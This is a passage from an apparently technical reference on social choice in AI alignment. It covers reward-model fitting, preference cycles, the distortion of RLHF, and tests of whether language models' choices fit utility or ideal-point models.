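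These assumptions make the theorem weaker evidence against reward models than it may appear. In the Luce model, an annotator ranks response i above response j with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where $\lambda_i$ is the weight of response i. This is exactly a Bradley–Terry model with rewards of $\ln \lambda_i$, so if we could ask the whole population, a single reward would fit perfectly. The cycles arise because we ask only a few people, so they are estimation error rather than a limit on what a single reward can represent. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, they disappear as the number of annotators grows.

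In an impartial culture, adding more annotators doesn't remove the cycles, but the majorities approach 50–50, and chance decides which way they go. But the three groups in the medical example would still produce two-to-one majorities no matter how many people we asked. Neither version of the theorem shows that such groups are common.

A cycle can also be harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the votes, so a chatbot that always gives the fourth response is unaffected. They prove that Nash learning, without its penalty, settles on a single response exactly when one response beats all the others. In the Luce model, such a response also becomes unlikely as the number of responses, $n$, grows. With three annotators, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

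### Splitting the loss in two

So far we have treated the responses as a fixed list. A reward model sees only their embeddings, so it must give the same score to responses with identical embeddings. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Jing Dong, Yaoliang Yu and Pascal Poupart work out how this affects the fit.

Let p be the share of annotators who prefer one response to another, and q the share that the reward model predicts. Let $\tilde p$ be the average of p over all the pairs that the embedding can't distinguish from this one. The excess loss is the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds that of a model that knows p for every pair. It splits exactly into two parts:

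$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[D(p\,\|\,\tilde p)]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[D(\tilde p\,\|\,q)]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs. The embedding loss comes from merging responses that people judge differently. The agreement cost comes from differences that remain visible but that the scores don't reproduce. The split is exact because the model makes the same prediction for all the pairs it can't distinguish, so only their average affects how well that prediction fits.

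Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the same two-thirds cycle. Suppose the full embedding places a at (1, 0), b at (0, 1) and c at (1, 1), and a coarser one keeps only the first coordinate, which merges a and c. Against b, a wins two thirds of the time and c wins one third, which averages one half. The comparison between a and c also averages one half, because the coarse embedding doesn't distinguish them. Every comparison is therefore a tie under the coarse embedding, and equal scores fit the data perfectly.

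With the full embedding, the model can distinguish all three responses, but the best it can do is still to give them equal scores. This reference's calculation of the loss for each comparison between two different responses gives:

| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both coordinates | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The total and the disagreement among the annotators are the same in both rows. Two thirds of them still prefer c to a when the model uses the coarse embedding, and the agreement cost is zero only because that embedding doesn't distinguish the two. An embedding that put every response at the same point would have no agreement cost whatever people wanted, so a low agreement cost isn't evidence of consensus.

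### Can a richer embedding make the fit worse?

If a richer embedding keeps all the distinctions that a coarser one makes, it can't have a higher embedding loss. But it may reveal cycles that the coarser one had averaged away, and these add to the agreement cost. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the excess loss, with one term that falls as the embedding becomes richer and another that reflects the probability of a cycle. They conclude that both the smallest and the largest embeddings can be worse than one in between.

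This conclusion doesn't hold if the reward is fitted as well as the embedding allows. Any set of scores that is possible with the coarse embedding is also possible with the richer one, because the model doesn't have to use the extra distinctions. A richer embedding therefore can't raise the lowest achievable total. If it increases the agreement cost, it reduces the embedding loss by at least as much. This argument is original to this reference.

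Dong and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data, joke ratings (Jester), the Sushi rankings, and human judgements of chatbot answers (MT-Bench). They embedded the real items with two standard text encoders. For each number of dimensions, they grouped items with the same embedding and fitted one score per group. As the number of dimensions increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. They report that the sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, though for MT-Bench they say only that this may be true.

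If each embedding keeps the distinctions of the one before, as in the artificial data, a complete fit can't produce such a minimum. The fitting procedure may have stopped too early or given some pairs the wrong weight. In the experiments with direct preference optimisation (DPO), Dong and colleagues averaged the chatbot's existing rewards within each group instead of refitting its policy for each embedding, and those averages can fit worse as the groups get smaller. Estimation error, which this analysis leaves out, is still a good reason to prefer a medium-sized embedding when data are scarce.

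They also simulated ten rounds in which each fitted reward shifted the data towards high-scoring responses, much as happens when developers collect new comparisons from a retrained chatbot. The total excess loss rose over the rounds. This can happen even with a perfect fit, because each round compares a different mixture of responses.

### What the fitted reward measures

Even when no single reward fits everyone, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores, provided the data are unlimited and each response's reward can be set freely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn response. As noted earlier, the fit reproduces each response's average share of wins. The predicted share always rises with the reward, so ranking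 by reward gives the same order as ranking by Borda score.

People often credit this result to Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who stated it for RLHF in 2024. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929.

A response that most people like best can lose under this rule. Suppose 60 annotators have the ranking abc and 40 have the ranking bca:

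| Response | Average share of wins | Fitted reward | Annotators who rank it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 60% | 1.24 | 60 |
| b | 70% | 1.55 | 40 |
| c | 20% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three options a, b, c from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a. A majority prefers a to b and a to c, and everyone prefers b to c, so a reward that ranks them a, b, c would agree with every majority. The Bradley–Terry fit instead puts b first, because everyone prefers b to c. It predicts that only 42% of annotators prefer a to b, when 60% do. Both rankings fit on a line with b in the middle, so an ideal-point model would represent every annotator's ranking exactly.

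Whether b is the worse choice depends on how much people care. Put a at 0, b at 4 and c at 10, as in the first section. If the 60 annotators are at 1 and the 40 are at 6, the total distance is 300 to a and 260 to b, so b is better. If the 60 are at 0 instead, the totals are 240 and 320, so a is better. Each annotator ranks the three options the same way in both cases.

The result also depends on which responses developers include. In this example, b has the highest reward only if c makes up more than a fifth of the responses sampled for comparison. Adding paraphrases of c can therefore change the winner from a to b, even though nobody wants c. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and co-authors that weights each response by the share of the embedding space closer to it than to any other response. Near-copies then split a weight, but the embedding determines which responses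 count as near-copies.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this turns the Borda rule into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat. In the example, response a would win. The majority vote also discards the size of each majority, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority.

In practice, a reward model can't score each response independently, so it may contradict even a unanimous preference. Suppose an embedding records only length, and three responses have lengths of 1, 2 and 11. Everyone likes the longest best and the one of length 2 least. A linear reward can only rise or fall with length. A rising reward orders two of the three pairs correctly and a falling reward orders one, so the fitted reward rises and ranks the response of length 2 above the one of length 1. Luise Ge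 and co-authors proved that linear rewards can fail in this way under a wide range of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

### How much average utility can one reward lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the harm to users by dividing the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that training produces. A method's distortion is the worst case of this ratio. It resembles the metric distortion of voting rules, but each user's utility for a response can be any number from 0 to 1 and need not come from a distance.

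They assume that each user chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are β times that user's own utilities. The larger β is, the more reliably people choose what they like better. With β = 2.2, someone with the strongest possible preference follows it 90% of the time, and with β = 10 they follow it almost always. For large β, the distortions are roughly:

| Method | If the chatbot may give any response | If it must stay close to the original model |
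|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per user | β/2 | β/2 |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF or DPO | β | At least exponential in β |

The figures come from Gölz and colleagues, except for the upper limit on RLHF in the middle column. They had proved a limit of order β², and Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered it to

$$\beta\,\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

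which is 5.07 for β = 5. None of the limits in the middle column depends on the number of responses, because the randomness in people's choices reveals something about how strongly they feel. Without it, as Alipour and Goyal note, the Borda rule has no finite guarantee at all.

We can see where β/2 comes from by comparing a response x with a policy that x doesn't beat. A utility difference of t raises the chance that a user chooses the better response above one half by at most βt/4, and by at least $s_\beta t$, where $s_\beta = 1/(1+e^{-\beta}) - 1/2$. Let G be the average amount that users would gain from x, counting zero for those who would lose, and L the average amount that they would lose, counting zero for those who would gain. Since x doesn't win more than half the time, $s_\beta G$ is at most βL/4, so G is at most K times L, where

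$$K = \frac{\beta}{4s_\beta} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

Nobody can lose more than the utility they already have, so L is at most the policy's average utility. The average utility of x is therefore at most K times the policy's. No response beats the policy that Nash learning finds, so this limit applies to that policy.

No method can do much better if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose β = 10 and there are 100 responses. About 32% of users get a utility of 1 from response x and 0 from the others. The remaining 68% get 0 from x and 0.1 from each of the others. The first group almost always chooses x, and the second chooses it 27% of the time, so x wins half of its comparisons. Every other pair is also split 50–50, so the pooled data can't distinguish x from the other responses. Yet x has an average utility of 0.32, compared with 0.07 for each of the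 others. With 100 responses, any method must choose at least one of them no more than 1% of the time, and x could be that one. Its average utility would then be at least 4.5 times the average utility the method can expect to achieve. This example was constructed for this reference.

### Is RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner"?

The exponential figure in the table applies when training must keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour. The danger is easiest to see when the training comparisons contain responses that the chatbot never gives. The following example is also original to this reference. Suppose β = 10 and there are three responses:

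| Response | Who benefits | Average utility | Share of wins against w |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Everyone gets 1 | 1 | – |
| x | Everyone gets 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| y | 2% of users get 1, the rest get 0 | 0.02 | 1.0% |

The original chatbot gives x and y equally often and never gives w. But 99.8% of the responses in the comparison data are w, perhaps because they came from a better model. The rewards for x and y therefore depend almost entirely on comparisons with w, where y does slightly better. If training lets the chatbot choose between x and y but not give w, it learns to give y, whose average utility is 25 times lower than that of x.

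With β = 20, a similar example where only one user in 10,000 benefits from y gives a ratio of 5,000, although w must make up an even larger share of the data. With β = 2.2, y has to benefit about 40% of users to come out ahead, and the ratio is only 1.25. The exponential result is therefore alarming only if people's choices closely follow their utilities. Gölz and colleagues also show that the ratio has no upper limit for a given β if the two responses in a comparison aren't drawn independently.

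Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply to Gölz and colleagues in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), whose subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. Oko and colleagues study RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how high or low a reward can be, and focus on the mismatch between the responses in the training data and those the model gives before RLHF. The exponential result of Gölz and colleagues is for RLHF without clipping and allows any amount of mismatch.

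Both differences matter in the example. If the comparisons came from the original chatbot, they would compare x with y directly. Users would choose x 97% of the time, so training would favour it. If developers kept the skewed data but clipped rewards at 3 below w's reward, x and y would have the same reward, so training would not change the chatbot. Its average utility would be 0.26, about half that of x. Neither calculation gives a general guarantee, but both suggest that developers should check whether their comparisons resemble what the chatbot writes.

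Neither change would help in the example with 100 responses, because the pooled win rates there contain no useful information, but asking each user a second question would. If each user compares x with two different responses, and the user's two answers are independent, 37% of users choose x both times, compared with 25% for a typical response. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole mixture of preferences in a population. RLHF and Nash learning don't benefit from the second comparison, because both pool the answers before using them. Gölz and colleagues prove that the lower limit of about β/2 still applies to both methods however many comparisons each user makes.

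## Do the preferences of AI systems fit an ideal-point model?

Researchers can also record the choices made by AI systems that were trained on people's comparisons. They ask a language model many times which of two outcomes, answers or policies it prefers, then fit the same preference models they would fit to a person's answers. Whether or not the system wants anything, the fitted model summarises its choices and may predict new ones.

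### Utility functions for language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, an algorithm chose the most informative pairs to ask about.

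They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that the system chooses x over y is

$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so this model, like Bradley–Terry, can't represent a circle of majority choices.

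The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly drawn triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% when choices are made by coin toss. But random triples are an easy test. Many contain outcomes as different as receiving $10 and an asteroid devastating the Earth, and such triples will rarely form a cycle even if the model chooses erratically between similar outcomes.

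Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. On the transitivity index in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's frontier models and Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.000, and Qwen 3 8B scored lowest, at 0.957.

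Whether these utilities guide behaviour is less clear. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models gave their highest-utility answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions, but *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between the fitted utilities and what the models do.

### One ranking is not a geometry

A utility function produces a single ranking, which always fits on a line. A perfect fit to a utility function is therefore evidence of consistency, but not of Euclidean geometry.

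Mazeika and colleagues also predicted utilities from a weighted sum of each model's internal activations, and for larger models this worked almost as well as fitting every utility separately. A weighted sum has the geometry of an inner-product model, which describes a system that always prefers more of some quality.

To test whether AI systems have ideal points, we need to fit several rankings using the same placement of outcomes. The rankings can come from different systems or from one system under different prompts. The space must have few dimensions, because 23 models' rankings of 500 outcomes would fit exactly in 23 dimensions whatever the models chose. We should then compare the fit with that of a single ranking shared by all the models. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, so a shared ranking might already predict most of their choices.

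The sizes of utilities are harder to establish than their order. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models' estimates of what a person would pay for things. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be indifferent to swapping the first for the second plus $10. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. These answers are about a person's preferences, though, not the models' own choices.

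### What a political map leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues also measured utilities for 150 proposals about US policy and drew a map with principal component analysis, the method that Polis uses. The main axis separated left from right, and most AI systems were close together. As with Polis, the map doesn't imply that a system prefers the nearest proposal. It also leaves out any differences that its two axes don't capture.

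The politicians' positions on this map come from simulations rather than real people's survey answers. Mazeika and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B prompts such as "You are Joe Biden" to simulate more than 30 politicians and party averages. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's and 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's. One AI system can therefore occupy very different positions on the map, depending on the persona in its prompt.

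*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares AI systems with real parties. The systems vote for or against motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, and a projection places them and the parties in a two-dimensional space based on political scientists' ratings of the parties. The projection gives every system a position, even if no party would vote the way it does. A system that sides with the far left on half the motions and the far right on the other half could land beside a centrist party. Checking how many of a system's votes its position predicts would show how well the position describes it.

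*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compares language models with people in Brazil, Chile and France. Its tests vary the order of the proposals and whether the ends of the left–right scale have verbal labels. As its title states, the models compress the geometry of people's preferences. Correlation alone would not reveal this compression, because halving every difference leaves a correlation unchanged.

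### Judges whose verdicts run in a circle

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two others gave the better answer. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models as judges of three chatbots' answers to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive for 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on which three chatbots it compared. The rate was highest when all three were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%, close to what coin tosses would produce.

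Much of this non-transitivity came from the order of the answers. When Xu and colleagues swapped the answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed its verdict on at least one of the three pairs for more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles when the order made no difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order, but its verdicts were non-transitive more often.

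Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 chatbots when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions. Averaging had hidden the cycles in its verdicts on individual instructions, much as majority cycles become rare in large electorates.

### How the order of options creates and hides cycles

Suppose a system has no preferences and always picks the option it sees first. Its choices depend entirely on how we arrange the pairs:

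| Pairs as shown | Apparent preferences |
|---|---|
| a or b, b or c, a or c | The ranking abc |
| b or a, c or b, c or a | The ranking cba |
| a or b, b or c, c or a | A cycle |

A habit of picking the first option can look like a perfect ranking of the options or a cycle of preferences. If we ask every question in both orders and average the answers, each option wins half the time and both patterns disappear.

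Mazeika and colleagues interpret such habits as expressions of indifference. When they offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, then swapped the order, it picked option A both times. It consistently chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices. This is good evidence that GPT-4o was nearly indifferent, but a strong habit could also override a real preference. Changing the value of one option, as they did here, helps show how strong the habit is.

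*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 with reasoning switched off. The models judged which of two moral violations was worse. The violations came in six sets of decreasing severity. Each set had one violation for each of seven moral principles, which gives 21 pairs. The five models saw every set in both orders, for a total of 60 sets of choices.

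In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely choice in every pair. By this reference's calculation, random choices would do this in about one set in 400, so the model's choices were far from random. A single misplaced pair can also make a set fail this test. But reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 cases.

### One system with two ideal points

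Grok's fourth set shows what an averaged ideal point does. Its ranking under one order was almost the reverse of its ranking under the other. Both rankings fit on a line, where closer means "more wrong", if we put Grok at 2 for the original order and at 10 for the reversed order:

| Violation of | Position on the line | Rank, original order | Rank, reversed order | Rank from the averaged point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
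| Sanctity | 0 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Physical care | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Liberty | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Authority | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Emotional care | 11 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Loyalty | 13 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

The average of the two ideal points is 6, which is also the position of fairness. A model that uses this average as Grok's only ideal point predicts that Grok will rank the fairness violation as the worst, but Grok ranked it fourth both times. The model gets 8 of the 21 pairs wrong in the original order and 10 in the reversed order, or 43% overall.

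No other single point would give fewer errors, because the two rankings disagree on 18 pairs and any single ranking must contradict one of them on each pair. Adding dimensions doesn't help, because the error comes from ignoring the prompt. The positions and error figures are this reference's own calculations, and other placements could change which violation the averaged point ranks first.

Using two ideal points removes the error but doesn't show that Grok has two moral outlooks. In each of the 18 pairs, Grok favoured the violation in the same position on the screen both times, so a habit of choosing by position could explain most of the difference.

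Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's choice probabilities over all 12 sets. For every model except Llama 4, the averages fit a single ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets. Physical harm came first or second in 28 of those 36 individual rankings, so the averages do reflect a tendency across prompts, but they can't predict the answer to any particular one.

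### When the task changes

The order of options shouldn't affect anyone's choice, but it may be reasonable to choose differently in different tasks. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put the same choices into five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video script, and a neutral question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B and two Llama models, and let the models reason before choosing.

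When Llama 3.3 70B compared countries on qualities such as "better vibes", changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's output.

With 50 outcomes like those of Mazeika and colleagues, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, but the overall rankings remained very similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. By this report's rough calculation, the rankings from two contexts would differ on about 9% of pairs. A single ranking for both contexts would then be wrong about 4% to 5% of the time, far less than in Grok's case.

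The disagreements between contexts can still matter. In a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other contexts. Any single ideal point would be wrong in at least one of these contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues also report that the highest ratio between two outcomes' utilities across the five contexts was typically 2.47 times the lowest. This figure needs some caution because the ratio depends on which outcome is assigned zero utility (they chose "no change") and becomes unstable for outcomes whose utilities are close to zero.

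### Several rankings under the same prompt

Some inconsistency remains even when the prompt stays the same. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In one dilemma, a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

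Chawla and colleagues tested a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a beats b and b beats c, then a must beat c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c. The models violated this condition even when the wording and order were fixed, and the researchers conclude that no single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the models' choices.

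This doesn't rule out the utility model of Mazeika and colleagues, which allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others. Suppose a, b and c have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. Then a beats b 84% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time, but a beats c only 69% of the time. The condition fails even though the means give one consistent ranking. A cycle, like the one in the car dilemma, is stronger evidence against the model.

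Chawla and colleagues instead propose that a model switches between several consistent rankings, like the people in the earlier section whose rankings change from one question to the next. In most cases, this predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did. The number of rankings varied widely. For the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of almost five.

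Several rankings don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings, which together accounted for 41% of its choices, and 41st out of 50 in its main one. A mixture of rankings can also fit better than a single ranking without fitting well. Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture could reproduce their models' choice probabilities exactly, and one could in only 13 of the 60 sets.

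### Separating a cycle from a stable preference

Pooling answers from different prompts can create a cycle or hide one. If three prompts lead to the rankings abc, bca and cab, the pooled answers form a cycle, as the same rankings did for three voters. If one prompt produces a cycle and another produces the same cycle in reverse, the pooled answers may look like indifference.

Researchers therefore need to record the prompt and the order of options with every answer, and check for cycles before pooling the answers. Suppose a system prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Repeating each question unchanged many times shows whether the cycle arose by chance. Swapping the options shows whether the choices depend on their order, and rewording the question or changing the task or persona shows how far the choices depend on the prompt.

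If each prompt on its own gives a consistent ranking, we can keep one placement of the outcomes and give the system a separate ideal point for each prompt. If the cycle persists under a single prompt and in both orders, no fixed ideal point can represent it. The system may be switching between rankings, or it may compare each pair in a different way. The second case would require a model that assigns a number to each pair.

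Separate ideal points always fit the recorded answers at least as well as a single point, so the comparison should use a space with few dimensions and test predictions on pairs left out of the fit. The extra points are justified if they predict the answers on those pairs better than a single point does.
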